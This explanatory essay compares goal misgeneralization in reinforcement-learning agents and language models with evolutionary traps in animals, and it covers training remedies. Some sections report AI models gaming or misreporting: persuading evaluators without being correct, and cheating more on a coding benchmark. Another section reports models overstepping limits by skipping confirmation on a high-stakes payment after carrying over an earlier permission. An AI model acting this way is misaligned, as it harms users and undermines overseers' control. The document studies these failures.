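Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce general skill, because an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves becomes incompetent when the level changes. A proxy must also correlate with the intended objective during training and diverge from it later.

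*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the second condition formally. Two goals have the same set of best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for one goal is very poor for the other. If training can produce any capable agent that does best in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. This proves that the failure is possible but does not show how likely it is.

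The two goals don't have to agree in every training situation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training in which a share α of levels separates the proxy from the intended goal. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Suppose training stops when the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent pursuing the proxy can then pass whenever

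α ≤ ε.

If the goals call for different behavior in 1% of levels and training tolerates a 2% shortfall in performance, the agent can ignore the intended goal in all of those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in simplified versions of the maze and key games, varying α, the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the right goal, between 0.001% and 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10% when the proxy was the corner or the keys, but 1% was enough to prevent the failure when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. A training method that looks for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score usually worked with a lower α.

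### Why the proxy may be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might favour a proxy over the intended goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, as when an agent can learn to move right without learning to recognize a coin. It may also give more frequent feedback, as when keys are scarce and an agent picks them up more often than it opens chests. The experiments do not measure how much each factor contributes.

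In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that an agent learned simple policies before more complex ones. The agent was a mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Next it learned to take a direct route to the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Only later did it go straight to the cheese. Each of the early stages lasted a long time and ended fairly abruptly. An estimate of the policy's complexity rose from about 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

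Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between reward and complexity. For an idealized learner, the simpler policy stays ahead while

δλ > (n / ln n) × δG,

where n is the number of episodes, δλ is how much more complex the better policy is, and δG is how much more reward it earns per episode.

If the complexities differ by 200 and the better policy earns 0.05 more reward per episode (δG), the learner switches to it after about 43,000 episodes. If the cheese is away from the corner only a tenth as often, δG falls to 0.005 and the switch takes about 530,000 episodes. If the cheese never leaves the corner, δG is zero and the learner never switches. The formula describes an idealized learner, and nobody has yet worked out exactly how ordinary training relates to it, but the experiment supports the predicted order, from simple policies to complex ones.

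Simplicity is hard to judge in advance, though. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects such as red crosses or black rings in mazes. Most agents went through two stages of training with different objects. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes for each pair, and scored every object based on the agent's choices. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, even though they had never had to choose between them in training.

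Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The specific shapes and colours probably matter, since crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Preferences learned in the first stage also persisted through the second. When both goals shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. Two agents trained on the same objects in a different order could therefore end up with different preferences.

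### Lost skills, wrong goals and wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to any learning system, whether or not it learned from rewards, that could still do what its developers intended but whose behaviour fits a different goal. They count a system as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, relative to learning it from scratch.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains points for visiting the correct next sphere and loses points for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing points,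 although it could observe its past rewards and could have stopped following and tried other orders.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it lowered the score less. A stuck agent scores about zero, but the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner scored far lower than one moving at random.

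Sometimes an agent's success changes its environment. In another of their games, an agent earns points for collecting apples and loses them when monsters catch it, while shields protect it and destroy the monsters. An agent trained in episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had also trained with no monsters left, and they did not make this mistake.

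Langosco and colleagues propose a numerical test for telling a wrong goal from a lost skill. Let τ be the path an agent takes. They calculate its probability if the agent was pursuing one of a list of possible goals, p_agt(τ), and its probability if the agent was following a fixed rule with no goal, p_dev(τ). If the agent earns little reward but

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

it has misgeneralized its goal. They tried the test on artificial paths in a small grid. For paths that led directly to the goal's old position, the probability that the agent had a goal was over 99.9%. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a list of the goals an agent might have.

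A badly specified reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The feedback rewarded persuasive answers whether or not they were correct. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was only for coins.

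Researchers can distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by applying the training reward to the new behaviour. A misspecified reward still gives a persuasive wrong answer a high score, but an agent that misgeneralizes and runs past the coin scores badly.

This comparison requires knowing what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It might have learned from harmless questions to be informative, and then done the same with harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded advice like this. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

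### Looking for the goal inside the network

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a misgeneralizing agent failed to learn the intended goal or learned it alongside another. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated this question by examining the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During that agent's training, the cheese always appeared within a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze.

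The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that marked the location of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with those the network produced in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly by encoding where the cheese was.

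The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers. The agent then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

This agent had learned to seek both the cheese and the corner, not just the corner. The layout of the maze helped determine which one it went to.

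In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest that a CoinRun agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin, its intended goal, at all. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. When this program was given the game's images, it handed over control 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never without it. When it was given only the agent's internal activity, it handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges.

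This evidence is indirect, since the second program might have missed a faint signal. Langosco and colleagues' agent may also have had some sensitivity to coins, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, even when its training coins had always been at the end of the level.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports finding similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model. A small network trained on the model's internal activity could estimate the model's distance from its goal in a grid, with an average error of 3.16 before the model reasoned about its route and 2.67 afterwards. These estimates alone do not show that the model used the information to choose its moves.

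*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers cannot reliably read goals from a network's internals, because very different networks can pursue the same goal. Its evidence comes from up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Other programs could not tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. This is a good reason to doubt that goals can be read from weights alone, but a weaker objection to the work of Mini and colleagues, who changed the activity of a working network and observed what the agent did. They also already knew to look for cheese, a hint that researchers studying a language model may not have.

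### Language models

A language model can pick up the wrong goal from a few examples in its instructions. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknown values. In each, the model asked the user for the values and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled new problems with one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, although its instructions said to answer once all the values were known.

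Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a more extreme failure through reinforcement learning. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next, they rewarded it for answering questions labelled A correctly, but not for using either name.

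| | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |
| Model's accuracy before the rewards | 40% | 40% |
| Model's accuracy after the rewards | 63% | 0% |

The drop to zero occurred because the rewards had led the model to answer almost always as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. The model had not lost knowledge, since the questions were identical apart from their labels. Rewarding answers to B questions instead had the opposite effect.

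Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a weighted mixture of policies:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, π₁ and π₂ are Alice's and Bob's policies, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Reward on A raises Alice's weight and leaves her policy mostly unchanged, including what she does with B.

In another version of the experiment, each character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Again, rewarding one label reduced accuracy on the other. This version is a clearer example of competently pursuing the wrong goal, because refusing takes little skill, while giving the next letter requires knowing the correct answer.

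The researchers built this failure into the model before they began rewarding it, and they say it may not resemble failures that arise naturally. Their experiment shows that rewarding a model for correct answers in one setting can make it worse at the same questions in another, but they did not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

Agents built from language models often receive their goals in written instructions, but these goals can change during use. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, followed such agents through interactions of up to about 140,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The agents' goals moved further from the original instructions the longer they had spent on another task. When asked what their goals were, the agents generally gave answers that matched their behaviour. In one setting, agents that had drifted nearly always described a mixture of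 the old goal and the new one.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found a related problem in recent Claude and GPT models. Many agents now keep notes for later sessions. In these experiments, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note. In a new session, the same model received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as making a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account.

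Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With notes, the rate was 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The appropriate action was the same with or without notes, so the comparison isolates the notes' effect.

In another version, the user asked the agent to prioritize speed on the current task. Of the 575 notes that five models wrote afterwards, only 32 limited this priority to that task. Most recorded it as a standing goal, and Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary confirmation in more than half of the high-stakes episodes when given these notes.

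Careless wording explains only part of the problem. When the researchers supplied the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, Sonnet and Opus still acted unsafely in 10–60% of episodes. The transcript showed that the permission was for a minor chore, but the models applied it more widely.

Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74% but hardly changed Claude Fable 5's.

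The notes changed the models' behavior without changing their weights, so unlike the CoinRun agent, the models did not learn this goal in training. The behavior is also easier to undo, because the same models acted safely in nearly every high-stakes episode when they started without the notes.

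## How populations and training procedures correct the error

The language models in the last experiments acted safely again as soon as they started a session without their old notes. Animals in evolutionary traps and agents that learned the wrong goal in training have no such quick remedy. An animal may learn from its mistake, its population may evolve, or people may change its behaviour or surroundings. Developers can retrain an agent on different situations.

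### Why learning often fails

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor and colleagues (2019) classify an animal's mistakes using a three-by-three table of its possible responses and the kinds of thing it may encounter.

| | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Correct | A beetle courts a bottle | A predator eats a toxic toad |
| Avoid | A bird stays out of a good restored habitat | A penguin flees from tourists | Correct |
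| Ignore | An animal passes over a nutritious new food | Correct | Prey let a new predator come close |

To learn from a mistake, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and change its behaviour. Learning can fail at any step. In muddy water, fathead minnows cannot see a new predator well enough to learn about it. An animal that always flees from tourists never finds out that they are harmless. Male house finches prefer to feed beside sick finches, and any illness they catch comes too late for them to connect it with the meal.

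Some traps allow an animal only one response in its lifetime, because the mistake is fatal or the choice comes only once. In other traps the animal survives but gets misleading feedback. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish. This saves them flying and fills their stomachs, but this fish is poor food for their chicks. To escape, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time, so its ability to learn helps keep it in the trap.

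Past unreliability can also delay learning. Suppose one feeding place used to be empty on half of days and another on only 5%. If neither place had changed, the chance of five empty days in a row would be 1 in 32 at the first and about 1 in three million at the second. An animal should therefore abandon the second place sooner. If the first place has permanently stopped providing food, the animal may keep treating the empty days there as bad luck.

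An animal can correct the opposite mistake, avoiding something good, only if it occasionally tries what it has been avoiding. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how long the animal can use what it learns. Suppose its usual food gives 5 units per meal, and an unfamiliar food has a 30% chance of always giving 10 units and a 70% chance of always giving nothing. With ten meals left, an animal that tries the new food once and then eats whichever is better can expect 61.5 units, compared with 50 if it never tries it. With two meals left, it can expect 9.5 units if it tries the new food and 10 if it doesn't. Greggor and colleagues therefore expect long-lived animals to sample more, and animals whose ancestors lived among many poisonous foods to sample less.

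### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

Animals learn some associations very quickly, such as the link between a food's taste and later sickness. Conservationists have used this to protect the northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial that hunts frogs and other small animals. The highly toxic cane toad, which people introduced to Queensland in 1935, has wiped out quoll populations across northern Australia. A quoll that attacks a large toad usually dies before it can learn to avoid toads.

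O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, gave 31 captive-raised young quolls a survivable version of this encounter. Each received a dead toad that weighed under 2 grams, too small to kill a quoll, and was laced with a chemical that causes nausea. Another 31 received no training. The team then fitted all 62 with radio collars and released them where toads lived.

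The two groups met similar numbers of toads. Toads caused seven of the eight deaths that the team could reliably explain, and five of those seven victims were untrained males. The estimated chance of surviving from one day to the next was higher for trained animals of both sexes:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 94% | 84% |
| Males | 88% | 58% |

The differences between the groups are more trustworthy than the percentages. A daily survival rate of 58% would leave fewer than 1% of untrained males alive after ten days, yet the team recorded only 13 deaths among all 62 quolls. Some animals left the area or lost their collars, and the team couldn't always tell whether they had died. The benefit is also less certain for females than for males. A model in which training helped only males had some support, but the best model, in which both sexes benefited, had 3.3 times as much.

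The training worked because quolls that became ill after eating a tiny toad generalized and avoided large ones. The same tendency to generalize that leads animals into traps helped the quolls escape one. However, most of the monitoring lasted only about a week, and the experiment did not test whether trained quolls' young would avoid toads. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest dropping nausea-inducing baits from aircraft ahead of the advancing toads, so that wild quolls learn to avoid toads before they meet a dangerous one.

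### Snakes that evolved to refuse toads

Red-bellied black snakes also eat frogs and die from eating toads, but they seem unable to learn from a bad experience. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator* (2006), Phillips and Shine fed 16 snakes from toad-free areas a mouse or lizard containing a nearly lethal dose of toad toxin. The dose more than halved a snake's speed for over a day. Afterwards the snakes ate the same kind of prey as readily as before.

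Even so, snakes from areas with toads were less likely to eat one. The researchers collected 12 snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 from places without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and, on another day, a dead toad with its main poison glands removed. All 24 ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none from toad areas did.

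The snakes from toad areas were also more resistant to the toxin. A standard dose slowed their swimming less, and resistance was greater where toads had arrived earlier. Repeated small doses did not make other snakes more resistant, so the difference probably did not come from experience. Toads had been in Australia for 67 years and black snakes breed at about three years old, so the changes took fewer than 23 generations.

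Phillips and Shine had only indirect evidence of evolution, because they did not breed the snakes. They point out that toads could have killed the less cautious snakes in every generation without the survivors passing on their caution, although they think this unlikely. The snakes could also have evolved a better ability to learn from one bad meal. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports similarly enhanced avoidance learning in fish that live alongside cane toads.

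The toad-free snake populations already contained variation that selection could act on. Half of those snakes refused to eat a toad, although neither they nor their ancestors had ever met one. This tendency probably brought no benefit before the toads arrived.

### City moths that fly less to light

Street lamps have had a similar effect on the spindle ermine moth, a small European species. In *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution* (2016), Altermatt and Ebert collected young caterpillars from brightly lit towns and from dark countryside and raised them under the same conditions. They released the adult moths at one end of a large cage and counted how many entered a light trap at the other end within eight hours. Moths from the lit areas responded 30% less strongly to the light.

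The University of Basel's *City Moths Avoid the Light* (2016) reported that urban moths had "learned" to avoid light, based on tests of almost 1,050 moths. The experiment points to inheritance instead, because the moths had grown up in a laboratory and had never flown past a street lamp.

The moths may have inherited smaller wings rather than an aversion to light. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the same moths, which had been frozen since the experiment. Urban males' wings were 3.9% smaller in area than rural males', and urban females' wings were about 2% narrower than rural females'. Moths with smaller wings were less likely to have flown to the light, although the evidence was clear only in females.

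Urban moths may therefore reach fewer lamps because they fly less in general. If so, they have escaped the trap partly by losing mobility, which may also make them worse at finding food and reaching new habitat. Lamps may not be the only cause, because scattered patches of habitat in a city can also favour insects that stay where they are. Van de Schoot and colleagues add that the results could have been influenced by the caterpillars' mothers or by the caterpillars' own first days in the wild. Raising a second generation in the laboratory would test this. According to *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, there is still little evidence that any species has evolved in response to artificial light.

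### An adaptation that became a trap

Evolution can also lead a population into a trap. Edith's checkerspot, a North American butterfly, used to lay its eggs on a small native plant, *Collinsia*, in a meadow in Carson City, Nevada. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain, on which more of the caterpillars survived. The butterflies evolved a growing preference for the plantain until they all depended on it (Singer and Parmesan, 2018, *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response*).

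In 2005 the owners removed their cattle. Grass then grew and shaded the plantain, and the caterpillars, which need warmth, died out within about three years. *Collinsia* grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect, so the population could have survived if some females had still used it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, Singer and Parmesan had predicted the extinction in 1993.

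While the cattle were there, choosing the plantain increased fitness, so the preference was an adaptation. It became dangerous once every butterfly chose the plantain, because selection needs differences between animals to act on. When the plantain failed, there were no *Collinsia* users left for selection to favour.

The grass soon thinned out, but the meadow had no checkerspots from 2008 to 2012. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies from elsewhere recolonized it and laid their eggs only on *Collinsia*. The correction therefore came from populations that had never adapted to the plantain. Singer recalls in *A poison'd chalice tale* that he and Parmesan found the butterflies when they returned to confirm the extinction. The cycle could start again if the cattle return.

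### Changing the trap instead of the animal

Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trap can destroy a population that falls below a critical size before adapting. Robertson and Blumstein therefore advise conservationists to reduce the damage immediately, which may also give animals time to learn or evolve.

The recommended first steps are to confirm that animals prefer the harmful option, estimate how much it harms the population, and find the cue that attracts them. Conservationists can then make the trap less harmful, less accessible or less attractive, or make a better option more attractive. White grids make solar panels less attractive. The brewery made its beer bottles less attractive by removing the bumps, and the male jewel beetles then went back to females. Moving felled timber to central depots keeps it away from endangered bark beetles and could raise their breeding success by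 5% to 23%. Lamps at the base of lit bridges keep swarming mayflies close to the water, where their eggs can hatch.

Such measures are not always enough. Young African penguins travel to cold waters that used to be full of fish but are now overfished. Experimental fishing closures increased the penguins' population growth by as much as 1% a year, but the South African population has been falling by 5.6% a year. Turtle nests in Florida have multiplied since the state began controlling beach lighting, with green turtle nests increasing a hundredfold. Other conservation work was going on at the same time, however, so better lighting may explain only part of the increase.

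Most of these remedies also leave the old preference unchanged. A remedy that removes all the harm also removes the selection against the preference, so people have to maintain the remedy indefinitely. The checkerspots' history suggests how risky it is for a population to depend on the way people manage its land.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Developers of an artificial agent can similarly change either the situations it will meet or the agent itself. More training corrects the agent only if it includes situations in which pursuing the wrong goal leads to a worse score. To make this precise, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a game level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if at least one is not. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are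 distinguishing.

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution, so an agent can score well by pursuing the proxy when few levels distinguish it from the intended goal. If such levels make up one in 1,000 and the agent loses a full point in each, its average loss is 0.001 points per level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. For a policy π in a level θ,

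G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, which is a second program, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the adversary raises the share of distinguishing levels from one in 1,000 to one in two, the average loss from pursuing the proxy rises from 0.001 to 0.5. The agent can no longer score well without learning the true goal. Nobody has to know in advance what the proxy is.

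The ideal version of this method, minimax expected regret, looks for the policy with the lowest regret when the adversary picks the worst possible mix of levels. This provably prevents goal misgeneralization. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level the adversary could have chosen, and therefore an average regret of at most ε on any mix of those levels, including the mix it meets after training. Maximizing the average score gives no such guarantee when distinguishing levels are rare.

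Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well, because the adversary could fill the training with mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing. Their regret is also zero, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not choose them.

### What happened in the experiments

No practical adversary can search every possible level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The simpler one samples levels from the ordinary distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for the agent to train on. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to these levels and keeps the altered versions that produce high regret.

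In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. Ordinary training needed about ten times as many. When ACCEL could use the exact best score for each level, it largely prevented the failure in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

In practice the best possible score is usually unknown, so the researchers also estimated regret using the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance. Suppose it could open all three chests but has never opened more than one, and still opens one on each attempt. Its estimated regret is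 zero, which gives the adversary no basis for keeping the level, although the true regret is two chests.

The adversary also cannot amplify levels that do not exist, so the simpler method could not prevent the failure when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL still could, but only if its random changes could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese.

The method also needs a reward that is correct in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. An adversary that looks for high regret could then make matters worse by concentrating training on the developers' mistakes. The researchers expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, because those systems would also be better adversaries. That seems reasonable for finding distinguishing levels, but a better adversary would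 not correct a wrong reward.

### When the right examples are missing

Other methods try to influence what a system learns when its training examples do not distinguish between the two goals. An agent can hand control to an expert in unfamiliar situations, as in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, but it has to recognize that they are unfamiliar.

Two methods from 2025 apply to language models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model still used capitals but mostly answered in English. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

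In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues identified patterns of a model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts, and blocked those patterns during training. They tested this on models that begin giving harmful answers to general questions after training on a narrow task. Blocking the patterns cut such answers about tenfold without changing the training examples.

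Both methods can work without distinguishing examples, but someone has to name or recognize the unwanted trait. Choosing levels by regret requires distinguishing levels but no knowledge of the proxy. Developers who have neither distinguishing levels nor knowledge of the proxy would get little help from any of these methods.

### Correcting the error in time

Selection also has difficulty correcting a preference that has not yet done any harm. While cattle grazed the Nevada meadow, butterflies that depended entirely on the plantain did at least as well as those that could also use *Collinsia*. This was like training an agent without levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Developers can sometimes add such levels before the agent needs them, but selection cannot act on an environment that has not yet occurred.

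Even when the harm appears, correction requires some individuals or attempts to do better than others. The snakes had this variation, but the butterflies had lost it. In training, the variation comes from the agent trying different actions. If it never reaches cheese placed away from the corner, the training algorithm has no successful attempt to reinforce. The agent in the keys and chests task failed for a similar reason, since it rarely opened enough chests to show that a better score was possible.

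A major advantage of training is that mistakes do little harm. An agent that runs to the wrong corner a million times wastes only computing time and can start the next level unharmed, whereas the snake population became cautious because less cautious snakes died. O'Donnell and colleagues gave quolls some of this advantage by replacing a deadly toad with one that only made them sick. An AI agent loses this advantage when it starts acting outside training. If it sends a real payment to an unverified account, developers can use the mistake to train its successor, but the money may be gone.

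## Comparing the animal and artificial failures part by part

Natural selection and training both keep features that worked and change those that did not. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) identifies five elements in both processes: an entity whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. In natural selection, the entity is a population and its features are inherited traits. In training, the entity is a single system and its features are its weights or behavioural tendencies.

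Butlin grants that the analogy is imperfect. Some parts match much better than others.

| In animals | In artificial agents | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Reward | Partial | Both determine what persists, but reward can follow every action, and people can choose the wrong reward. |
| Genome | Weights | Poor | A genome helps to build a nervous system, which may then learn. The weights already are the policy. |
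| Cue | Proxy | Partial | Both went with success in the past, but an animal perceives a cue, while an agent's proxy may be only a direction of movement. |
| Past environment | Training distribution | Close | Each is the range of situations that shaped the behaviour, and common situations counted for more. |
| Changed environment | Deployment | Partial | Both contain situations that did not shape the behaviour, but selection continues there and training usually stops. |

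Reward can give much finer guidance than reproduction. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it adjusts that estimate in proportion to the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is two moves away, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each adjustment removes the whole error. When the agent first reaches the coin, its estimate for the last move rises to 10. On the next attempt, its estimate for the move before that rises to 9, although that move brought no reward itself. By contrast, the number of a mayfly's surviving young depends on all its traits together, so selection can separate their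 effects only by comparing many mayflies.

The last pair in the table matches better if the agent never stops training. Shah and colleagues trained one such agent to chop trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where cleared land never regrew, it could not recover. An animal population in a trap must likewise adapt before it dies out.

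### Extrapolation and broken correlation

A cue can mislead because it goes beyond its natural range or because it stops predicting what it used to predict. Let c be the value of a cue and y a good outcome. In extrapolation, the animal or agent meets a value that hardly ever occurred before:

P_old(c) ≈ 0.

In a broken correlation, the value is familiar but the outcome has become less likely:

P_new(y|c) < P_old(y|c).

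The gull chick's response to the banded rod is a case of extrapolation. The chick's ancestors never met such a rod, so there was no earlier correlation between that stimulus and food that could break, and a real bill still brings food. The sprayed wood and the moved coin are cases of broken correlation. The wood's leaves are no greener than before, but the insects have gone. In the game, the coin is no longer at the right-hand end of the level, which looks the same as it always did.

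Image classifiers often fail in this second way. Shah and colleagues cite a classifier whose makers deliberately chose training pictures in which every wolf was in snow. It then labelled any picture with snow a wolf and any other picture a husky, so a husky in ordinary snow was labelled a wolf.

Asphalt that polarizes light more strongly than water combines the two failures, a broken correlation and extrapolation. Eggs laid on the road die because polarized light no longer guarantees water. The insects also choose the road over a nearby river, because their attraction keeps growing beyond the natural range. The broken correlation alone would produce an equal-preference trap, but extrapolation makes it a severe trap. The dry asphalt near Budapest stayed within the range of natural water, so it did not combine the two. The 99% tray of black oil is a clearer example.

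The two failures also call for different remedies. An alarm that detects unfamiliar inputs could catch a striped rod or a 99% polarizer, but it would miss a sprayed wood. A coin moved to mid-level is an unfamiliar sight, but the features the agent follows are familiar, so a monitor with access to the whole screen might detect the change, while one limited to what the agent uses would not. Extra training can address either failure, if it includes unrewarded values beyond the old range for extrapolation, or levels that separate the proxy from the goal for a broken correlation.

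### Which cases are goal misgeneralization?

Shah and colleagues required each example to meet three conditions. The system must behave well in training and badly afterwards, it must visibly keep its skills, and its new behaviour must be almost optimal for some non-trivial task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used scores to check for this kind of failure. Their agents still did well in levels where the proxy and the true goal agreed. In the other levels they scored well on the proxy, so their low scores on the true goal came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from lost skill.

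In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses two further marks of a goal in animals, both proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. They are plasticity, which means reaching the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence, which means correcting for disturbances along the way. Nagel did not count a knee jerk as goal-directed.

| Case | Is skill kept? | Does the behaviour fit another goal? | Result |
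|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent passing the coin | Yes, it still avoids obstacles | Yes, going right | Goal misgeneralization |
| Mayfly over asphalt or black plastic | Yes, it flies and lays normally | Yes, laying eggs on a polarizing surface | Passes |
| Turtle hatchling heading inland | Yes, it crawls well | Partly, reaching the brightest horizon | Borderline |
| Moth circling a lamp | No, it may stall, flip over or crash | Not clearly, at close range | Capability failure |
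| Gull chick pecking a rod | Yes, it aims and pecks | None evident | Reflex |

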